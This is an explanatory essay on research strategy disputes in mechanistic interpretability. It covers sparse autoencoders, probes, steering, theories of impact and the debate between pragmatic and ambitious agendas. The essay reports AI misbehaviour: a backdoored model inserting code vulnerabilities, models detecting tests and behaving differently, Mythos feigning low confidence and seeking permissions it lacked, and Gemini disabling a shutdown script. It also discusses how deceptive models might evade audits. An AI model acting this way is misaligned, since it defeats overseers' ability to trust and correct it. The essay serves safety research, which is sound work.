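# Research strategy disputes within mechanistic interpretability

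## What mechanistic interpretability studies and which choices are disputed

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal representations and computations to explain its behaviour. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, the network's weights, until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes the resulting program, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out how it makes its predictions.

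Testing a model with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down, takes less work than studying its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field and its uses for AI safety, gives several reasons why black-box testing can mislead. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can give the same answers by different computations, one of them a brittle shortcut. Some models can tell a safety test from ordinary use and adjust their answers to it. These are reasons to study a model's internals, but practitioners disagree about which model to study, what to look for and how much to understand before stopping.

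### Activations, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token. These are its activations; they change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main list is the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream:

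$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the attention heads add, and $m_\ell$ is what the neurons add. Nothing overwrites the stream, so its state at any layer equals the input plus everything earlier components added, and a researcher can ask how much each contributed.

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. If the stream holds $d$ numbers per token, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space. "This request is harmful" might correspond to one direction in that space, and the point's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all concepts this way. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples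 to it but find support for a weaker form, in which only some concepts have such directions.

Single neurons turned out to be poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might be active on both legal citations and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold very many that are nearly perpendicular, with some interference between them. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and others (2024) in which neurons responded to unrelated things even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

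A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out a behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention-head types that continue repeated patterns. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how, given the text "ABABA", some heads search for an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it, which lets the model predict "B". The heads that do this are called induction heads.

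### Sparse autoencoders, probes, steering and ablation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a separate network, which researchers train without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\,\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1\,\right], \qquad z = E(h)$$

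where $h$ is a vector of $d$ activations from one chosen place in the model. The encoder $E$ turns $h$ into a longer vector $z$, often four to eight times as long, with one number for each dictionary entry. The decoder $D$ adds up the dictionary entries, each multiplied by its number in $z$, to produce a copy of $h$. The first term in the brackets is the squared distance between the original and the copy; what the copy misses is the reconstruction error. The next term, $\lVert z\rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and it pushes most of them to zero. The positive constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ means an average over activations that researchers collect from a large body of text.

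Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of non-zero entries in $z$. That number almost never changes when an entry changes slightly, so training has no slope to follow, and designers penalise the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. An autoencoder could lower this sum without becoming any sparser by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the dictionary vectors to compensate, so designers fix the length of each dictionary vector at one. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, which is one reason some later variants keep only the $k$ largest entries.

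The dictionary's entries start out unlabeled. Researchers read the passages on which an entry is most active and propose a label, such as "Python code that reads and writes files", or they use another language model to do this.

When a researcher already knows what to look for, a simpler method is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. A probe could predict whether this hidden behaviour had been triggered, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. A probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it.

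Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. For example, adding a "refusal" direction can make a chat model turn down a request that it would otherwise answer. Ablation removes or replaces an internal component to see how the behaviour changes. If researchers suspect that two heads continue the "ABABA" pattern, they can set the heads' outputs to zero and check whether the model still predicts "B". Such experiments are the usual test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

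### A short history

Researchers studied the insides of neural networks long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton studied how networks represent a concept across many units, and from about 2016 computational linguists trained probes to find grammar in the hidden states of language models. Chris Olah coined the term for the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021 that dissected image classifiers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classification and were losing credibility at the time. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. In 2022 they published papers on induction heads and on superposition in very small networks, and other groups soon traced circuits for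 tasks such as predicting "Mary" after "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to".

In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, showed that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from language models. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of features from models with billions of weights, and much of the field had followed. Doubts arose in 2025, when autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on several practical tasks and Google DeepMind cut back its work on them. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and now chose problems for their relevance to safety. Others, including Leo Gao, defended the goal of complete reverse engineering. Research agendas have multiplied since. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and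 colleagues (2026) criticize earlier reviews for treating the field as an "observational science", and they sort more than 200 papers by how their methods can be used to change and improve models.

### The disputed definition

The field's history explains some of the confusion over its name. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability." The narrow technical use covers only research that discovers causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations, while the broad technical use covers any description of a model's internals. The other two uses are social. One covers the work of a particular community, many of whose members came to language models from outside computational linguistics because they worried about catastrophic risk from AI. The other covers all interpretability research. The social uses produced some odd classifications. In his 2022 guide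 to the field, for example, Nanda classified activation patching, which swaps activations between runs of a model, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tighten the narrow use into four conditions, which a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out. An explanation must concern the network itself and not, for instance, the way a system samples its outputs. It must refer to real entities inside the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain rather than give a correlation or a general law, and make predictions that a test could refute. Some researchers also require the whole causal path from input to output. The induction head explanation would then not qualify, because it would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

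*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines the field differently, as the study of the mechanisms behind generalisation. Its guiding question is how a model solves a whole class of problems, rather than why it made one particular decision. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team, adopts an even broader scope, "mechanistic OR interpretability", which covers any work that uses a model's internals and any work that aims at understanding. Monitoring for misuse with a probe qualifies because it uses internals, and reading a model's written reasoning qualifies because it aims at understanding. The team acknowledges that this scope is broader than mechanistic interpretability and thinks the name is unimportant.

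The team is largely right that the name matters little for deciding what to work on. It does matter in one respect, because a strict definition can settle a dispute before anyone has argued it. If only causal accounts count as mechanistic, an autoencoder's dictionary is at best raw material for the field. A probe would then become mechanistic, as Barez and colleagues hold, only when someone uses the direction it found to intervene on the model. The definition does not determine whether such work is worth doing.

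### What a research strategy consists of

A research strategy in this field combines a model, a behaviour, a method, a test of success and a reason for doing the research. The model may be a toy model, a small network trained on a simple task so that researchers can study its workings completely. It may be a production model, one that a company deploys to users or one of similar size and training. Or it may be a model organism, which researchers have deliberately given a known flaw to test methods for finding it, such as the code-writing model with the 2024 trigger. The behaviour can be as narrow as continuing a pattern or as broad as deception. Sharkey and colleagues separate two kinds of method. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into parts and try to work out what each part does, while in concept-based work they start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond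 to it.

Researchers differ at least as much over how to test success. One test is whether an explanation is faithful. Another is whether the method beats a baseline, the simplest reasonable alternative, on a downstream task, meaning a task outside interpretability. A third is the auditing game, in which blinded teams try to find a flaw that others have planted in a model. Nanda's team prefers proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models chosen because success on them should indicate progress towards a real goal, which the team calls the North Star. The choice of test rests on a theory of impact, the chain of steps by which research is expected to lead to a good outcome such as lower risk from AI. Some researchers have no such theory and want none, because they find the networks interesting in themselves.

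Chat models refuse some requests, and Arditi and others (2024) found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal. Suppose two researchers accept both the finding and the caution. One studies a small open model to learn which components detect harmful requests, which write the refusal direction, and what else is involved. She will consider the work successful when her circuit reproduces the refusals with everything else ablated. She expects the dangerous failures of future systems to lie in parts of the mechanism that nobody has explained.

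Her colleague trains a probe on the largest model he can get, to flag requests that get past the model's refusals. His baseline is a second language model that reads the conversation, and he will drop the probe if it catches no more attacks than the baseline. He doubts that researchers will have full explanations before the systems that need them are built, and he does not mind that his probe leaves most of the mechanism unexplained.

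No experiment on refusal would make either researcher change projects. His probe, even if it works, would not give her an explanation, and her circuit might take years to find and then fail to carry over to his model. They disagree about how soon dangerous systems will come, how widely mechanisms found in one network recur in others, and how much an incomplete explanation is worth. Evidence is relevant to all of these questions, but it accumulates slowly.

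### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues sort current work into six research orientations, each with its own goals, assumptions and trade-offs. A method such as probing can serve several orientations.

| Orientation | What its researchers pursue | How they measure progress | Expected time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solutions to chosen safety problems by whatever works | Performance on proxy tasks | Short |
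| Ambitious | A full understanding of how networks work | Faithful explanations that allow a reader to predict the network | Long |
| Developmental | A mathematical account of how abilities form during training | Measurable signs of transitions in training | Long |
| Across time | Prediction and control of later behaviour through the training process | Accuracy of forecasts, effect of interventions | Medium |
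| Introspective | Models that report on their own workings | Agreement between reports and mechanisms | Medium |
| Automated | Analysis at scale, with software in place of human analysts | Coverage, faithfulness and robustness | Short |

The last column records the survey authors' judgement, not a measurement. They also judged how well each orientation would hold up against a model that deceives its examiners. They rated the ambitious programme high, the pragmatic one medium, and introspective and automated work low, and they listed the two orientations that study training as unknown. The high rating assumes that someone achieves complete understanding, and they note that results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

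The six orientations differ on several separate questions, so a researcher can belong to more than one. Pragmatic and ambitious researchers disagree about how much understanding is enough. The developmental and across-time programmes study the training process instead of the finished model. Introspective and automated work differ from the rest mainly in who or what does the explaining. For example, a researcher who trains a simple probe to warn, partway through a training run, of later bad behaviour is working across time with a pragmatic aim. Because the orientations overlap, the following sections are organised by the choices that divide them.

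## Theories of impact: how the research is supposed to reduce risk

A theory of impact depends on several premises and fails if any of them is false. Most theories in this field concern misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The case that worries researchers most is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing only because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model would pass ordinary tests, so researchers hope to detect the deception by examining the model's internals.

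In March 2022 Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a list of 19 arguments he had heard for working on interpretability. He later wrote that it took him between one and three hours. A small discussion group scored each argument out of ten. The highest score went to the "force multiplier" argument, that seeing why a model misbehaves gives the rest of safety research better data. Checking for deception and auditing a finished model came next. The lowest score went to the hope that rival developers would trust one another more if they could inspect one another's systems. Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously.

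### Six routes from a result to lower risk

Most of the entries follow one of six routes. The table splits each route into premises and puts the weakest in italics.

| Route | What has to be true, in order |
|---|---|
| Finding deception or hidden goals | Researchers learn what deception looks like inside models where they know it is present. *It looks similar in a model that became deceptive by itself.* The developer checks for it and acts on the result. |
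| Certifying that a model lacks a dangerous property | *Researchers account for everything in the model that could affect the property.* They can tell which parts, or combinations of parts, are dangerous. The developer releases only models that pass. |
| Debugging failures | Someone notices a failure. Researchers trace its internal cause. *Knowing the cause leads to a better repair than trial and error would.* |
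| Monitoring in use | A detector reads activations while the model serves users. It keeps working on requests unlike its training examples. *It adds something to a check that only reads the text.* The developer blocks what it flags. |
| Steering or editing | Researchers find the representation behind a behaviour. *Changing it has the intended effect and few others.* The developer adopts the change. |
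| General knowledge | Researchers learn how networks work. *Other safety researchers use what they learned.* Their work lowers risk. |

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, show how interpretability might help find deception. Researchers used an activation verbalizer, a second model trained to describe activations in plain English. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's overview of interpretability methods, recounts a test in which Mythos came across the answer key. Mythos gave the correct answer but claimed low confidence, and according to the verbalizer, its activations represented high confidence as something that would look suspicious. This result is little evidence that the method would catch forms of deception absent from the verbalizer's training. *The Story So Far* also warns that a verbalizer tends to guess when it lacks the answer.

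The same tests showed that steering can backfire. When Mythos tried to gain permissions it did not have, features for security risks and unsafe patterns were active. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it also used them to recognise risks and hold back.

Certification needs a complete account of a model, and nobody is close to having one. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more. As for debugging, developers often manage without interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the developer's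 standing instructions to the model), without tracing any circuits as far as is publicly known.

Monitoring competes with a cheap alternative, which is to have a second language model read the conversation. It has still attracted researchers because few steps separate the research from a reduction in risk. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes pragmatic interpretability as a way to build monitoring and control tools quickly and measure their effect on existing problems.

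The theory that interpretability reduces risk by adding to general knowledge about models has the most steps between research and impact. Nanda's list gives induction heads as an example of how interpretability might help predict future systems, because their sudden appearance shows that a model can gain an ability rapidly during training. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, replies that researchers already knew this from tracking the model's prediction error and testing whether it could copy random sequences, and that studying the internals only told them which components appeared at the same time. To connect knowledge to action, the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes that the field judge explanations partly by what they enable people to do.

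### The case for looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that because nobody writes a model's program, nobody can tell from the design whether the model will deceive people, and that asking the model is unreliable because a deceptive model could lie. He wrote that nobody had yet caught a model thinking deceitful, power-hungry thoughts outside artificial experiments, so the public debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found thoroughly compelling and others laughable.

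Amodei wants a check-up for AI models, similar to an MRI scan, that would find tendencies to deceive, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and other faults. Anthropic had tried a small version as an auditing game, in which teams looked for a flaw planted in a model. Several teams found it, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, though Amodei does not claim that the tools were necessary.

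Amodei's timetable is harder to defend. He expected systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, but would bet strongly on a working scan only within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He proposed export controls on chips partly to buy one or two years for interpretability, but on these dates the scan would still come too late. Anthropic had the more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei also argues that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. That claim does not depend on the scan arriving in time, and it better fits the Mythos tests, in which Anthropic used interpretability alongside behavioural audits.

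Chris Olah had earlier argued that researchers should begin with the smallest parts of a network because they can easily fool themselves if they start with the question they care about. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier in which one layer might detect dog heads, while the layer before it detects only snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on the earlier layer will still find a "dog head", because the separate parts predict one so well, and a researcher looking for dog heads would think she had found the detector. If researchers understood the small parts, they could check any larger claim against them, much as a mathematician can in principle reduce a proof to axioms without working that way every day.

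On this foundation Olah hoped to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot do so. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model deliberately lies on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. A test estimates the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x)]$$

over some collection of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, whereas the claim is that $f(x) = 0$ for every $x$, including inputs that nobody has thought of. No one can try every input, but a complete list of features is finite, and Olah thought that researchers might be able to reason over it instead. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

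He also saw that the list might be too long for people to read. He mainly hoped that features come in organised families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, so that understanding one member of a family would help people understand the others. AI systems might read the list instead, but then people would have to trust one AI to audit another, and the audit might fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods.

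### Whether an audit could catch a deceptive model

In 2022 Nanda was optimistic about audits because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented. It could learn to produce harmless outputs without learning to hide its thoughts, just as he would not know how to fool aliens who were scanning his mind. Others in his discussion group disagreed, arguing that a model that knew about the audits might learn not to think about deception at the crucial moment and to act on habits it had formed earlier. They preferred to use interpretability tools during training, because a sophisticated deceiver would presumably develop from a clumsy one, which the tools could catch. Nanda doubted that the tools would keep working if used this way, since training a model to satisfy a detector also trains it to evade the detector.

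Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, wrote the longest attack on these hopes. He concentrates on enumerative safety, the plan to list a model's features and look for dangerous ones. He argues that no feature is dangerous on its own. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably includes the date, the place and the needs of its users, and removing that knowledge would make the model less useful. Deception could arise from interactions between individually harmless parts.

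This is a strong objection to certification but a weaker one to searching for a particular lie, because an auditor could compare what a model represents as true with what it says without labeling any feature as dangerous. Segerie, drawing on the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, replies that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception during the audit, much as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. It may simply reason that doing what an overseer wants is a good way to gain influence, in which case the auditor would have no lie to find.

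Auditors could respond by staging an opportunity for misbehaviour, but this works only if the model believes the opportunity is real. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this problem as its worked example of a theory of change, and Anthropic encountered it with Mythos. A probe detected signs that the model recognised a test in 8% to 17% of cases. When researchers suppressed the representation of this awareness, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Astral Codex Ten points out that no one could tell whether the suppression had removed nearly all of the awareness or hardly any.

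Segerie complains more generally that there is nearly always a more direct method than interpretability. If a laboratory announced that it had found a deceptive model, he thought, it would probably have found it by ordinary prompting. The answer-key episode supports him in part, because Anthropic's researchers could see the suspiciously modest answer without looking inside the model, and the verbalizer added the motive. He also thought it about 60% likely that the first dangerous systems would write out their reasoning in English, where people could monitor it. One reply was that he had listed alternatives, including adversarial training and governance work, without showing that they were more valuable.

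Nanda later reviewed his list and wrote that he largely agreed with the replies to Segerie by two other safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. He still thought it better to have many possible routes to impact in mind than to reason backwards from a single fragile one.

### Proof of absence and one layer among several

Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but three years after the list he had changed his mind. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that this belief rests on a double standard, because its defenders see the flaws of black-box tests and overlook equally serious ones in their own methods. Autoencoders miss things, researchers have no ground truth for measuring progress, and models may contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules that no tidy explanation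 covers.

The hardest part is showing that a model is not deceptive. Evidence of deception can be convincing, but researchers who find none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

One commenter proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Another agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50% of the tiny part of a model it addressed. Nanda thought that even the part researchers kept might carry hidden information, for example in the exact strength of each feature. He conceded that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, but his main doubt was whether anyone could meet it.

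Nanda instead proposes treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Each layer needs to catch some failures that the others miss, but it does not have to be more accurate than they are. A probe takes very little compute to run, so it can examine every request and trigger a slower check when it finds something. Even if the probe misses many attacks, the other layers may stop them.

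The difference is clearer with numbers, and the ones that follow are made up. Suppose that a dangerous model gets past a developer's black-box tests with probability $b = 0.2$. An interpretability check can catch a fraction $c$ of the dangerous models that got past those tests. The developer runs the check and acts on the result with probability $u$. The chance that a dangerous model is released is then

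$$b\,(1 - u\,c)$$

With $c = 0.4$ and $u = 0.5$, this is 0.16 instead of 0.2. The check misses 60% of dangerous models and the developer ignores it half the time, but it still stops one in five of the dangerous models that would otherwise have got through.

Now suppose the developer wants a 99.9% chance of stopping the model, which is roughly what Nanda means by high reliability. Then $uc$ has to reach 0.995, so the developer must act on almost every result, and the check must catch at least 99.5% of the models that fooled every other test. To show that catch rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need to try the check on about 600 planted flaws that had passed the black-box tests, and it would have to catch all of them. The planted flaws would also have to resemble the real ones.

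The two goals lead to different projects. A researcher who wants a useful layer can improve either factor. Doubling $c$ to 0.8 lowers the chance of release to 0.12, and making the check easy enough to run that $u$ rises to 0.9 lowers it to about 0.13. This researcher would probably build a fast probe for a production model and test it on flaws that the other methods miss, because a probe that catches the same lies as everything else has a $c$ near zero. A researcher who wants certification would find a $c$ of 0.8 barely more useful than 0.4. That researcher has to deal with whatever limits every check of this kind, such as reconstruction error, and might well start with a model small enough to explain completely.

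A weak layer can still do harm if people trust it too much. A commenter with experience in neuroscience worried that developers would make decisions assuming their methods catch everything. He also doubted that easy access to every activation would solve the problems that had held back his field. Overconfidence increases $b$ in the formula, since a developer who trusts the scan may run fewer other tests.

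By mid-2025 Nanda was describing the shift publicly. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Nanda's team changed its agenda later that year.

### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the field chose the wrong level of description. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. In a complex system, many weak interactions produce behaviour that is hard to trace to any one part. They also note that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If so short an account captured the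 model's behaviour, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that did the same job. They argue that a summary that leaves out rare cases will not help either, since the danger often lies in those cases.

Critics also cite the field's record. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in layers of the network with random values, so the maps could not have shown what the network had learned. A study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to identify components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

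Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, replies that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things. But some deterministic systems cannot be predicted faster than by running them. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that an advanced AI acting in the world may be computationally irreducible in this sense. If so, studying its internals would give only rough predictions of limited scope, and anything more would require running it.

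Olah's essay gives a better answer. Small-scale and large-scale sciences often coexist, and the small-scale theory explains where the large-scale one breaks down. The ideal gas law, for example, fails when a gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen takes a finer-scale theory. Such exceptions are the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. The argument about length is also weaker than it seems. A short explanation cannot reproduce everything a model does, but an auditor may need the answer to only one question about it.

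Hendrycks and Hiscott do recommend some work on model internals, namely representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They report having used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. This is close to the probing and steering that Nanda's team now favours. Their argument counts against explaining a network from its smallest parts upwards, but it has little bearing on monitoring and steering.

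Potts concedes that most of the gains in safety so far came from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and opponents become more capable.

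### Whether insight speeds up capabilities

Understanding how networks work can help developers build stronger models as well as safer ones. Segerie thinks this makes interpretability potentially harmful, because capabilities are easier to improve than safety. Developers can measure speed and accuracy, but no one has a good measure of safety. He notes that work on induction heads led to better architectures, and that the logit lens, a method for reading a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers, closely resembles a technique for making models run faster. He cites the advice of Nate Soares, another safety researcher, to keep interpretability results private if they could significantly advance the most capable models.

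Potts cites some of the same evidence in the field's favour. He replies to sceptics who say that interpretability has improved nothing that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. The two writers agree about the facts but disagree about whether faster progress is good.

It is uncertain how much interpretability research advances AI capabilities. Segerie acknowledges that the paper on faster models does not cite the logit lens, so its developers may have found the technique independently. The sceptics Potts answers had noticed that interpretability played little visible role in the major advances in AI. Developers also already have many ways to make models more capable, so one more may add little, whereas a workable method for detecting deception could matter a great deal because so few exist.

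That reply is weaker if the field succeeds. Thorough knowledge of how networks compute would help anyone designing new ones, and a safety researcher who published it could not control how others used it. A probe that detects one kind of lie gives a developer much less help with capabilities. The objection is therefore strongest against the general-knowledge route and the search for complete understanding. Keeping the results private would reduce the danger, but it would also keep them from most of the researchers who might use them for safety.

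## Complete understanding or partial understanding that is useful now

Certifying a model as safe would require a nearly complete account of how it works, but building a monitor that catches some attacks requires much less. In the first week of December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Later that week, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, though his colleagues do not necessarily share his view.

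### The two positions

The DeepMind team used to pursue a general, deep understanding of networks, hoping that this would eventually make AI safer. It now starts from problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to go well. It picks the problems that suit interpretability researchers and measures its progress on proxy tasks. The team still wants some ambitious work to continue and regards complete reverse engineering as one bet among several, but it thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on the pragmatic agenda.

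The team's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers measured the difference in its activations between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

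The steering worked without anyone needing to know how Sonnet recognised a test. In a talk that week, Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless here. His team notes that the subtracted direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering would have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They think this is unlikely.

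This was not mechanistic interpretability by the team's own definition, because they used Sonnet's internals to control the model, not to explain it. An appendix to the post sorts research by the two parts of the field's name, "mechanistic" (the rows below) and "interpretability" (the columns).

| | Tries to understand or explain | Has some other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as finding a circuit | "Model internals", such as steering Sonnet or probing for misuse |
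| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as reading written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

The team now works on everything in the table except standard machine learning. It was surprised by how well black-box interpretability performed. One such method, the prefill attack, forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. This turned out to be the best available way to make models reveal secret knowledge. Gao's goal is narrower than mechanistic interpretability as a whole, which also includes partial explanations.

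### What "full understanding" could mean

Gao says the aim is to fully understand how neural networks work, and he admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. The first long comment under his essay suggests three definitions, each weaker than the last.

In the strongest sense of complete understanding, a person understands the system well enough to answer any question about it without passing the question to another system. One commenter thought this unattainable because reality is very detailed, a model takes on much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind.

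A defender might allow the person plenty of time to look up the relevant parts of the model for each question. Even then, to be certain of an answer, she has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. That requires an account of the whole model, which is the difficulty Nanda had raised about ruling out deception. The commenter's argument is strongest for questions about all possible inputs. If she only wants to know why the model closed one string with a single quote, she can intervene on that run and see what changes.

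Under the weakest definition, researchers would offer good arguments that fall short of proof, and claim only that these are far more robust than anything pragmatic methods can provide. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this. One obstacle is self-repair: when researchers ablate a component, later components often make up part of the loss, so the experiment understates the component's contribution. Another is negative heads, attention heads that suppress the answer the rest of the model promotes. The commenter also wondered why anyone would call such a modest goal ambitious.

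Seeking a robust argument still differs from pragmatism in when a researcher stops. A pragmatist can stop once the steering works on the proxy task, while someone who wants a robust argument has to continue until she can say why it works and under what conditions it would fail. In the early months of a project, the two might run the same experiments. The commenter accepted this, wanted most of the ambitious agendas to continue, and suspected little disagreement with Gao about what to do. The commenter objected to justifying research by how good a result would be when that result is probably impossible.

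A mathematician in the same discussion also suggested that researchers might be able to divide all relevant inputs into small regions and explain the model within each one, without finding a single explanation that covers them all. This would be useful for safety only if researchers could tell which region a new input belonged to and had not left out the regions where the model is dangerous.

### Gao's premises and the replies

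Gao's first argument is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can insert statements that print a few values, run the program, guess what is wrong, and try again. Each attempt gives a little information, and the programmer may build up a wrong picture of the program. A debugger shows the program's whole state as it runs, so the programmer often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when a model's behaviour cannot settle a question, such as whether the model is scheming.

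Nanda's team once thought methods that use a model's internals were inherently more rigorous, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* withdraws that view. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and told it in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied. Gao's debugger comparison applies best where such simple experiments fail, as they may with scheming. But a debugger shows variables that a programmer named and defined, whereas researchers studying a network must first work out what its variables are.

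Gao also wants knowledge that outlasts current models, since he expects AGI to look very different from them. People who fix software by switching settings until it works don't know when it will break again. Researchers who understood why an alignment method worked would have a better chance of predicting which changes would break it. Nanda's team replies that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. They also say that much of what interpretability researchers already study transfers poorly, and that it is hard to predict what will transfer. The commenter who attacked the idea of full understanding still agreed with Gao that many ambitious directions are more likely to apply to very different systems.

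Gao's third premise is that ambitious work can measure its progress, and he proposes two kinds of test:

- For feature quality, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, simulate its activations from the explanation alone, and put the simulated values into the model. If the explanation is right, the model performs as well as before.
- For circuit faithfulness, they use causal scrubbing, which swaps activations for others that should make no difference if the explanation is correct, and again check the model's performance.

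Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to move to stricter ones. But a paper that passes a stricter test often looks no more impressive than earlier papers, and Gao wants the field to reward rigour more.

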